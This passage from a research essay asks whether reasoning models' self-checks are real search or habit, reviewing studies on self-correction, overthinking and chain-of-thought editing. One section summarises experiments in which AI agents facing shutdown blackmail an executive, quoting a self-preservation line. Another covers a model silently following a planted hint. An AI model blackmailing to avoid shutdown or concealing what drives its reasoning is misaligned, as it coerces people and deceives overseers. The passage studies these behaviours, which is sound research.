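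The mathematics results are more informative. The model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without, a gap of 18.35 points. But shifts may be more common on hard problems. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem, adjusting for the temperature setting, the gap shrank to 8.3 points. So differences between problems account for more than half of the original gap.

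The remaining 8.3 points don't show that shifts do harm, because two attempts at the same problem can already differ before either changes course. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. Sixty attempts go well, so the model has no reason to reconsider. Forty go wrong, and the model changes course in 20 of them, which corrects 5. Traces with a shift are right 25% of the time and traces without one 75%, even though no shift did harm. No comparison of finished traces can remove this kind of selection, because it depends on how the attempt was going when the shift began.

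Shifts didn't become more useful as training went on. But the training was short, and the smallest model's mathematics score rose only from 31% to 35%, so its checks had little opportunity to improve. The crossword results varied with temperature and showed no clear effect in comparisons within the same clue.

The study also includes an experiment, which avoids the selection problem. After each attempt the researchers queried the model again, with a sentence telling it to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.4 points, and the gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain. The counts behind this are more interesting than the total:

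| | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50,574 (23%) | 23,500 (23%) |
| Crosswords | 5,380 (7%) | 5,004 (62%) |

When the model reconsidered its answers on MATH-500, it corrected wrong ones and spoiled right ones at the same rate. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model with the same two rates that started at 66% accuracy would lose about 7 percentage points. On the crosswords, the model spoiled most of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly because 90% of its initial answers had been wrong.

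These percentages don't quite give a d′, because replacing one wrong answer with another counts as a hit but not as a correction. The true hit rate on MATH-500 is therefore above 23%, by an unknown amount. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reconsideration sentence from the benefit of a second attempt. The first attempt had a tight length limit, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been unfinished.

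### Right answers that turn wrong

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, used the term "Oops Moment" for a false alarm in which a model reaches a correct result, starts an unnecessary reflection and ends up with a wrong answer. The team saw this while training Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning. In one trace, the model wrote that it would double-check a correct result, brought in an irrelevant condition about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs", and wrongly answered 15. Such examples show that false alarms occur, but calculating d′ requires the rates of both false alarms and corrections.

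*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports both for newer models. The researchers used 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of characters spell out a phrase, because solvers often have to reinterpret a clue. The table leaves out the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested because the developers return summaries of the reasoning (GPT-5.5's averaged 154 characters). The last column counts only corrections as hits, so the true d′ may be higher.

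| Model | Wrong first answers made right | Right first answers made wrong | d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 15.8% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 5.3% | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.9% | 4.3% | 0.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.1% | 5.7% | −0.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3.9% | 11.1% | −0.5 |

The figures for Qwen 3.8 Max are the most reliable. They are consistent with the model correcting 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changing 6 of 101 right ones to wrong, which is a clear difference. Doubao's figures are consistent with 3 corrections among only 19 wrong first answers. Both models' figures cover only the traces in which a first and a final answer were available. Doubao was right in 86% of those traces but in only 41% of all its puzzles.

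A model can also identify a problem without correcting it. Across the eleven models, 33% to 67% of the traces that explicitly mentioned a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Doubao found 1,084 better interpretations while reconsidering and dropped 653 of them. A low hit rate may therefore reflect failure to correct errors as much as failure to detect them.

The evidence on how often later work spoils an answer is inconsistent. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in a trace with the alternatives that followed. On AIME 2025 and a set of hard science questions, the alternatives corrected only 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions, and there were at least 1.8 spoiled solutions for each corrected one. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the ratio was almost three to one, but Kang's team found that the same model gained 2.9 points there after its first answer.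 The most likely explanation is that a model can write a wrong alternative and still submit its first answer. The table in *FoE* omits cases where the first solution and the alternative were both right, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

### Finding the mistake

Rejecting a wrong answer does little good if the model then repeats the mistake that caused it. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) calculate how much it helps to locate the error. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, a single attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps and an 80% chance of getting each one right, that is about 1%. Ruling out one failed attempt barely narrows the search because so many others share its first wrong step, whereas ruling out that step eliminates them all.

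In their model, each time a check flags a step as wrong, that step becomes less likely in later attempts. If checks reliably find the earliest mistake after seeing it a few times, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with n, the number of steps in the solution. If they flag only steps in the second half, the chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is about 1,000 for a 20-step solution. A checker could therefore have an excellent d′ for final answers and still be almost useless for search.

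BIG-Bench Mistake tests this skill directly. It shows a model a chain of reasoning and asks for the first wrong step. Von Recum and colleagues ran it on several reasoning models, with these scores in per cent:

| Model | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Matching brackets | Sorting words | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 17.1 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.3 | 86.8 | 35.8 | 29.2 | 25.0 |
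| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 76.0 | 82.9 | 15.2 | 2.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 76.4 | 83.8 | 38.1 | 50.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.3 | 94.6 | 66.7 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| o3 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 88.7 | 64.3 | 82.7 |

Reasoning models are generally much better at finding errors than GPT-4, though the distilled Llama model does worse on two of the tasks. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3-30B. The thinking version does much better on brackets, deduction and sorting, and about equally well on the other two tasks. So these models can find errors when asked, but Tsui's blind-spot experiments show that a model may catch an error in someone else's text and miss the same one in its own.

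Models with vision seem to be weaker judges of their own answers. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning on geometry questions. Each model answered every question four times and then picked its best response. One 3-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% with a single answer, 46.4% by majority vote and 27.5% when it picked for itself. Hiding the picture while it picked raised the last score to 31.6%. The strongest model scored 60.1%, 61.9% and 59.9% by the same three methods, so picking for itself didn't improve its score either.

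### Signs of correctness inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain better information about its answers than its checks use. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden states of six open reasoning models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes at each token. They recorded these at the end of each passage containing an intermediate answer, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer was right.

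The probes worked fairly well. For an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model on competition mathematics, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 on the bell-curve assumptions above. A tenth of the way through a passage, a probe could already predict with about 65% accuracy whether the coming answer would be right, compared with 79% at the end.

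The researchers used a probe to stop the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough, which saved 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information efficiently. However, a probe could do well partly by recognising easy problems, on which most answers are right. The probes also transferred poorly between mathematics and logic puzzles in several cases, so they may have detected something narrower than correctness.

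The same probes could help test for habit. Within a single problem, a researcher could compare how often the model starts a check after answers the probe rates 95% likely to be right with how often it does so after answers rated 50% likely. If the model checks just as often in both cases, something other than its own signs of error is triggering the checks.

### Continuing from the same point

A researcher can measure what a check does by adapting Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method. The researcher cuts the chain of thought at a candidate answer, just before a check, and samples two groups of continuations. One group includes the check, while filler of the same length replaces every check in the other. The researcher then compares the two groups' final answers, separately for cuts at right answers and cuts at wrong ones.

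The traces were going equally well in both groups, so the selection problem disappears. Suppose that when the candidate answer is wrong, the model ends up right 35% of the time with the check and 10% without it, and that when the candidate answer is right, it ends up right 97% of the time with the check and 98% without it. If 80% of candidate answers are right, the check raises accuracy by 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 1 = 4.2 percentage points. The calculation subtracts the 10% because the model would have corrected those answers without the check, and a plain hit rate would count them as errors the check caught.

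Wolf and colleagues did part of this on AIME 2025. They sampled continuations from successive points in real traces and measured the share that reached the right answer. That share generally rose in successful traces but stayed low and fluctuated in failed ones. Passages of self-correction sometimes lowered it and sometimes raised it sharply, which suggests that a few checks provide most of the benefit. An average would hide this variation. But they only compared points before and after a passage, with no group that continued without it.

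Guo and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison of what happens after a model notices a conflict. From that point, they let the model continue with or without its earlier reasoning in view. Removing the earlier reasoning made the model much less likely to keep its wrong answer, but only modestly more likely to find the right one. Seeing its earlier reasoning seems to make the model keep its mistake even after it has noticed that something is wrong.

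A positive result from the four-step comparison would rule out bare habit for that kind of check, but a well-tuned routine could produce the same result. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the comparison with kinds of error that were rare in the model's training data. If the check helps a lot with algebra slips but not with, say, mistakes in an invented notation that the model can otherwise use correctly, it is probably a routine.

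## Looking for the behaviour where it cannot help

Search and a well-tuned routine should differ when the usual cues for checking are present but checking can't improve anything. A model that checks to get the right answer should stop checking in these cases, provided it can tell that checking is pointless. A model following a routine should keep checking, like the Sphex wasp inspecting a burrow it has just inspected.

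Researchers have looked for the behaviour in three cases where it cannot help: sums so easy that the model would not get them wrong, questions that leave out a fact the answer depends on, and answers the model has already checked.

### Thirteen ways to add 2 and 3

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) tested some early reasoning models on the sum 2 plus 3. On average, they used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary language models. Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 after 39 tokens, then reached it twelve more times, using 901 tokens in total. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. DeepSeek-R1 worked the sum with apples, then with fingers, then with two oranges and three bananas.

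For both models, on three sets of school mathematics problems, more than 92% of the traces that reached the right answer had it in their first solution. This figure leaves out traces that never reached the right answer, so the share of all first solutions that were right is lower. Both models also wrote more solutions for easier problems, much like the models that Kang and colleagues studied later.

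Nobody seems to have repeated the 2 + 3 test on the models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *TuringSpace* (2026), which gave ten current models interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The stronger models thought longer on harder tasks, while the weaker ones thought almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones. Models that thought more overall tended to solve fewer tasks (correlation −0.75). The best models may therefore be losing the habit of thinking at length about everything. But *TuringSpace* ranks tasks by their average failure rate across all ten models, so a task ranked as easy may still be hard enough for a weak model to justify long thinking.

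### Questions with a missing fact

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made questions that no amount of reasoning can answer. They made most of them by deleting one number from each of 582 grade-school problems. In one of the original problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to work out how many metres he runs in a week. This can't be worked out if any one of those numbers is missing.

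| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap and declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The four reasoning models wrote between two and four times as much when a number was missing from the question. The two ordinary models wrote slightly less, and they declined to answer more often than any reasoning model except o1. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are the fairest comparison because both started from the same base model. On the incomplete questions, the distilled model wrote ten times as much as the instruct model and declined about half as often. It also wrote "wait" 19.7 times per response on these questions, compared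 with 0.4 times on complete ones.

The reasoning models had usually detected that something was wrong. GPT-4o checked their traces step by step for doubt about whether the question could be answered, and found it in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average at the second step out of about 54. With 54 chances per trace, a judge will probably find some doubt in many traces for complete questions too, so the figure needs a baseline from such questions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates with a judge that looked for explicit recognition that information was missing, on questions that also covered history, science and medicine. A distilled 14B model detected the gap in 45.3% of cases and declined to answer in 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models therefore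 answered in about 60% of the cases where they had detected the gap.

This looks like a strong case of habit, since the model has the relevant information and continues anyway. Fan and colleagues also showed that the behaviour spreads easily by imitation. They fine-tuned an ordinary 7B Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. On grade-school problems, the model then wrote longer responses, especially when a number was missing, and declined less often.

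But carrying on may have been the best policy during training. If every training question has an answer, guessing sometimes earns a reward and declining never does. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* by training the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint in different ways. Reinforcement learning on answerable questions alone raised its AIME 2024 score from 37% to 65%, but lowered its score for handling missing facts from 22.8 to 8.7. The second score rewards asking for the missing fact or declining to answer, and penalises making the fact up. When about 30% of the training questions had a fact missing and the reward favoured asking, the missing-facts score rose to 51.7 and the AIME score was still 64%.

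Gu and colleagues tried a similar reward and also measured response length. Their simplest version gives 1 for a right answer, 1 for declining an unanswerable question and −1 for declining an answerable one, and does not depend on length. After training with it, the distilled model declined 52.7% of the unanswerable questions, and its responses to them shrank from 2,606 to 1,765 tokens, while its responses to answerable questions stayed about the same length. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's responses to both kinds of question got shorter, but those to unanswerable questions shrank more, from 2,839 to 1,200 tokens.

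The model seems to have produced much of the useless text because training never rewarded stopping. This weakens the case that the text is an idle phrase that appears regardless of its consequences. It doesn't favour goal-directed search over a routine triggered by cues, because training can also teach a model to stop such a routine when a number is missing.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

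Apparently useless checking is most common after the model has reached its answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), the text after that point made up 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens of five models.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, got even higher figures by cutting correct traces short and making the model answer. They found the earliest step after which the answer was right and counted every later step as redundant. Between 61% and 93% of steps were redundant, depending on the model and the test set. In one of DeepSeek-R1's traces, the problem asked for the sum of two endpoints in the domain of log x². The first step was enough to get the answer, 0. In the other 85, the model went back over the problem and considered, among other things, whether "log" meant the natural logarithm.

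The measure depends on knowing the right answer. If a model is cut off after one step and guesses correctly by luck, every later step counts as redundant, even though the model could not have known the guess was right. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that 64.3% of the thinking tokens of six open models came after the point of highest accuracy, and that accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points lower at the end than at that point. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates probably exaggerates that loss.

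### Checks triggered by an early guess

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question and reflects more when its reasoning disagrees with that guess, which might explain many of these checks. When DeepSeek-R1 counts the r's in "strawberry", for example, its guess is 2, its reasoning gives 3, and it keeps doubting the 3.

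To see the guess, they had each model answer every question 64 times without reasoning. They split the questions into two halves by how far the guesses were from the final answer. Traces in the half with the worse guesses were between 21% and 43% longer. The models took about equally long to reach a first answer in both halves, which suggests that the difference isn't simply due to harder questions producing both bad guesses and long traces.

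A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Dang and colleagues picked letter-counting questions on which a distilled 14B model guessed well, then fine-tuned the model on false statements about the answers. Its traces became 28% longer than those of a control model trained on false statements about other words. Fine-tuning on true statements about words the model had guessed badly made its traces 31% shorter than the control's.

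They also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached a first answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%. A model that can't see the question has less to check its answer against, so some of the lost checks could have been sensible. But accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on letter counting, and not at all on the logic and competition problems.

Comparing a result with a rough estimate is a good way to catch mistakes if the estimate is reasonably accurate. DeepSeek-R1's guesses at letter counts are right 55.8% of the time, and its final answers 99.2% of the time. So on at least 43.4% of the questions, the guess is wrong and the final answer is right. Even if the guess disagreed with every wrong final answer, which would be 0.8% of the questions, only about one disagreement in 55 would indicate an error. (This ignores errors that the checks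 had already fixed.) Disagreement with the guess does trigger the checks, but it is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that uncertainty about the next token is another trigger of this kind. Words like "wait" were two to four times more likely to be among a model's top 20 candidates at points where it was uncertain. A model compressed by rounding its weights to 3 bits can reach the right result and then add several "wait"s that the full model doesn't write. Uncertainty is a sensible cue for checking, but here it comes partly from the rounding.

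### Checks as cheap insurance

A good objection to much of this evidence is that a check that found nothing may still have been worth making, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down. The check's value depends on what the model could know beforehand. If training doesn't penalise length, even a small chance of catching an error justifies a check of any length.

If a right answer is worth 1, the value of a check is the gain in accuracy from the previous section's formula, minus the cost of its tokens. With e for the chance that the answer is wrong, c and f for the chances that the check fixes a wrong answer or spoils a right one, n for its length in tokens and λ for the price of a token, that is

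$$V = e\,c - (1-e)\,f - \lambda n$$

The table gives some invented figures for a check of 200 tokens that never spoils a right answer.

| Result to check | Chance it is wrong | Chance the check fixes it | Gain | Highest price per token worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard result, not yet checked | 20% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| A routine result, not yet checked | 5% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
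| The same routine result, same check again | 3.1% | 5% | 0.0015 | 0.000008 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.0001% | 40% | 0.0000004 | 0.000000002 |

(In the third row, the first check has found nothing, which lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 3.1%. The chance of a fix is only 5% because repeating a sum tends to miss the same mistake.)

When there is no penalty on tokens, all four checks are worth making. At 0.00005 per token, the penalty for each check is 0.01, so only the first two are worth making. A long trace about 2 + 3 is therefore compatible with search if training did not penalise length.

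Zhai and colleagues claim to prove a stronger result: when the reward ignores length, no policy that stops after a finite number of steps on average is optimal. In their model, a problem requires a certain number of successful steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with a fixed probability, and further attempts do no harm. Their proof works only if the policy can't tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose a problem requires 3 successful steps and each attempt succeeds half the time. A policy that counts its successes and stops at the third needs 6 attempts on average and is always right, so no policy can do better. A model adding 2 and 3 can also more or less tell when it has succeeded.

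Checks sometimes change right answers to wrong ones, as *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found too, so the insurance reply is also wrong to assume that they do no damage. For 2 + 3, the check in the table lowers accuracy if it changes more than about one in 2.5 million right answers to wrong ones. A check can help more on more realistic easy questions. Qwen3-32B scored 96.3% without thinking on the simple questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), so thinking could add at most 3.7 points.

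The reply is weaker when the question omits a necessary fact. Once the model has reread the question and confirmed the gap, c is practically zero, because more checking cannot supply the missing number. Training may still have rewarded guessing, but that would be a reason to guess quickly, and it doesn't explain why the model expresses doubt for 3,000 tokens.

### Putting a price on length

A better test, based on the table, is to penalize each token the model generates and raise the penalty slowly. If the model is checking in order to catch errors, checks of trivial sums should disappear first, then repeated checks, and first checks of hard results should last longest. If it is only repeating a phrase, a higher penalty should reduce useful and useless checks alike.

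Training a model with a penalty for longer reasoning can refine the cues that trigger a verbal habit, so that useless checks disappear first without any search. A penalty that appears only in the prompt gives the habit no time to adapt. The effort setting on many current models works somewhat like a penalty in the prompt. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 takes about 2.5 times as many tokens and lifts its average on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. So a lower setting removes some useful reasoning, but the averages don't show whether it removes the useless part first. Developers also train models to respond to the setting, which makes it a familiar cue. An unusual penalty would be a better test, such as a rule that the user must copy out every line of the reasoning by hand.

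Researchers who penalize length in training have to decide which text to penalize. *APR* (2026) argues that simple length penalties can't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones, so they risk removing both. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) penalizes only correct traces, according to how much longer they are than the shortest correct trace for the same question, so a model isn't penalized for working longer on a problem it fails. *ReGRPO* (2026) comes closest to the formula above. It penalizes an agent for each token of reflection, so reflecting raises the expected reward only when the expected gain from recovery is larger than the penalty.

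### What the penalties removed

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* reports results for each benchmark after training with its two penalties, one on reflection words and one on length. The table shows how much shorter responses became, with the easiest problems at the top.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 35% | 17% | 14% | 50% |
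| MATH-500 | 60% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| AMC 2023 | 61% | 45% | 43% | 37% |
| AIME 2024 | 51% | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 57% | 34% | 33% | 27% |

If useless checks disappear first, the cuts should be largest on the easiest problems. Qwen3-1.7B fits this pattern well. The three distilled models fit it only from MATH-500 onwards, since they cut least on grade-school problems. Their responses to those problems were already only about 700 to 1,000 tokens long, so there may have been little to remove. The penalty also pushes against this pattern, because it weights reflection words three times as heavily in traces with more than 80 of them as in traces with 40 or fewer. Accuracy mostly rose, and the largest fall was 4 points, for the Llama model on AIME 2024. Some of the gains on hard problems probably came from traces that now finished within the 16,000-token limit.

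Lengths can't show which checks disappeared. Chen and colleagues came a little closer by training QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer shortened responses that stopped either at the first correct solution or after a second one. On MATH-500, the original model scored 93.0% with 2,408 tokens. It scored 91.0% with 1,016 tokens after training on the first kind, and 92.8% with 1,331 after training on the second. This matches the insurance calculation, which predicts that one check is useful and the rest add almost nothing. But the two trained versions differ by only nine problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

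Gu and colleagues found that their simplest reward for declining also changed how models worked on hard problems that do have answers. Ineffective hesitation, as judged by a language model, fell by 40% in Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces and by 28% in the distilled model's. The share of 450 problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts rose very slightly. So much of the hesitation was unnecessary, and it decreased even though the reward did not penalise it.

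Dang and colleagues' results give less support to search. They fine-tuned the distilled 14B model on shortened traces and compared letter-counting questions with good and bad early guesses. If the model had dropped its needless reflection first, traces with bad guesses should have shrunk much more than those with good ones, but they shrank by 53% and 52% respectively. On AIME 2024, the traces shrank by 24% with bad guesses and 19% with good ones, and the model solved 15 of the 30 problems, down from 19. The shortening seems to have been largely indiscriminate, although training a model to imitate short traces differs somewhat from penalising it for long ones.

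In a full version of the test, the researcher would first estimate how much each kind of check helps by continuing the chain of thought from the same point with and without it. They would then increase the penalty for checking during training and record how often each kind still appears. To distinguish search from a retrained routine, they would also have to state the same penalty in the prompt of a model that had never trained with it.

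## Whether the goal-directedness is in the written trace or in the model

The tests so far show whether a model's checks depend on its goal, but not whether the goal is in the written text, in the policy that writes the text, or in neither alone. The location matters to anyone who reads traces for signs of agency, because a trace can't reveal much about a goal that the policy never writes down.

### Three answers

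In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) make the best case that the text holds the search. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word every ten seconds and forgetting the work after each word. A language model writes in much the same way, because only the text passes from one step to the next. (The software stores the model's earlier calculations to save time, but the model could redo them all from the text.) Two attempts at the same problem therefore differ only in the tokens the software happened to draw. If one attempt has ruled out factoring and the other hasn't, the difference must be in the text.

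Levy and colleagues don't think people can follow the search just by reading the chain of thought. A program could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 before using it, and the stored numbers would mislead anyone who read them. They suggest that a sentence about reconsidering an approach might likewise serve some other function for the model.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues instead that most of the reasoning happens in the model's hidden states and that the text is only a "partial interface". On this view the goal is in the model, and the text is its scratchpad or a by-product. The whiteboard analogy doesn't rule this out, because someone who knows the answer on reading the question will know it again after every loss of memory, without writing it down. Wang also considers a rival explanation, that extra tokens help mainly by giving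 the model more computation, as filler dots do. Wang treats hidden-state reasoning as a default assumption that better experiments could overturn, and accepts that the text contributes more to the reasoning in tasks that force the model to build its answer from explicit steps.

The third answer is that the text and the policy carry out the search together. It comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person and an external aid can form a single cognitive system. One of their examples, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) recounts, is long division with pencil and paper. Another is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) lists the main conditions for counting the notebook as part of Otto's memory: it is always there, he can use it easily, and he automatically trusts its contents.

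A model's own trace easily meets the first two conditions. It often meets the third too, since the ordinary models in Tsui's experiments did not correct most of the mistakes in their own text. *The Library Theorem* (2026) applies the same idea to a model with a store of files, and sensibly adds that a model counts as working alone if it can already produce the answer and doesn't use the files.

Critics object that one thing can depend closely on another without being part of it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Extended Mind* (2014) gives the example of the kidneys, which depend on the heart but are not part of it. Whether a trace is literally part of the searcher may be a matter of definition, but researchers can test whether the search fails without it.

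| Test | If the text holds the search | If the policy holds the goal | If only the two together search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the text, keep the model | The model follows the new text | The model returns to its old course | Changes matter where the model relies on the text |
| Change the model, keep the text | Any competent model continues about equally well | The result depends on the new model | Handovers work best between models that use text in similar ways |
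| Read the hidden state before the model writes | It reveals little beyond the question | It reveals the decision or the plan | It reveals a rough plan, which writing makes more exact |

The first two answers conflict less than they seem to. Anything that differs between two attempts at the same problem must be in the text, but the policy may hold what stays the same, which could include the goal.

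### Changing the text

Bogdan and colleagues found with their resampling method that sentences that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or backtracked affected the final answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Forcing the model to answer at each sentence instead ranked calculations highest, probably because that method attributes the effect to the calculation rather than to the earlier decision to do it.

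A few of the model's attention heads, the components that pick out earlier text to use, support this. They focus on a small number of earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and give little weight to calculations. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more effect on later sentences, although the average correlation was only 0.22.

The researchers tested one distilled model on problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The text is bound to matter on such problems, because nothing else differs between a right attempt and a wrong one, whereas no sentence could score highly on a problem that the model always solves. The more informative finding is that planning and backtracking affect the answer more than calculation does. So some passages of apparent deliberation do affect the model's answer, at least on problems of medium difficulty.

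In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a well-known scenario in which an AI agent facing shutdown can blackmail an executive over an affair. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models. They removed a sentence from a trace by resampling from that point, resampled again if the same idea came back later, and counted how many resamplings it took to get rid of the idea.

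Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and did not reappear after about one to four resamplings. Removing them also barely affected the decision, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 between the outcomes with and without them. With only two possible outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would be roughly the difference between blackmail in 50% of cases and in 53%. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a much larger effect.

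The result for planning sentences is partly true by definition. One of them proposes an email telling the executive that his affair will be exposed, and a trace without any such idea has few ways left to end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more interesting. Macar and colleagues take it as a challenge to the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail, and it is a good reason not to take statements about self-preservation at face value. But the experiment removes a sentence and leaves the policy and the prompt unchanged, so any tendency the policy has to avoid shutdown remains. To test for that tendency, a researcher would have to remove the threat of shutdown from the prompt.

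Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A model may therefore ignore an inserted sentence because the wording is unfamiliar, so many editing experiments probably underestimate how much the text matters.

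In another of their experiments, a distilled 14B model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. For each of 40 questions, the researchers picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the start of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

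The model that continued these traces had no access to the hint, so the text must have carried the bias in its choice of facts and emphasis. A trace that reached B without any hint would probably push the model towards B too, so the experiment is better evidence about text than about hints. The result fits the view that the text holds the state of the search, including parts a reader wouldn't notice. The word "wait" was also 30% less common when the model had seen a hint, perhaps because a suggested answer leaves the model with less to reconsider.

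### Changing the model

Von Recum and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the text and replacing the model. They disturbed traces 30% of the way through, as in their other experiments, and then had either the same model or a different one continue them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer.

| Model that continued the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
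|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Recovery from a disturbance evidently depends mostly on the model that continues the trace. Replacing the smallest model (1.5B) with QwQ-32B for the continuation raises recovery by 31 or 32 points, while changing the model that began the trace shifts it by no more than about 3 points. QwQ-32B recovers 97% to 99% of the time whichever model began the trace, but the 1.5B model reaches only 67% even when it takes over from QwQ-32B.

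That counts against the idea that a good trace is enough to sustain the search. But QwQ-32B could have done just as well by ignoring the inherited text and starting again, since the question was still in the prompt and all the models had solved every problem before. The handover also came early, when most of the reasoning was still to be done. Both models were trying to answer the same question, so the experiment can't show whether the second model took the goal from the prompt, the trace or its own training. A useful variation would have one model begin a number puzzle with a target of 31 and another continue it under a prompt that asks for 32.

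In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models increasingly long openings of traces written by three stronger ones. Alone, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of a set of AIME problems. With complete traces, they came within 0.2 points of the stronger models on average, which suggests that the text can transfer nearly all of the stronger models' advantage if there is enough of it.

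Much of that was copying. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer, but when they could continue the reasoning, 88% came before that point. The 88% overstates how much the unfinished traces helped, because the weaker models could have solved some of those problems alone. Still, their accuracy generally rose as they received more of the text. A weak model can use a strong model's partial work, even if the first 30% of a disturbed trace makes little difference.

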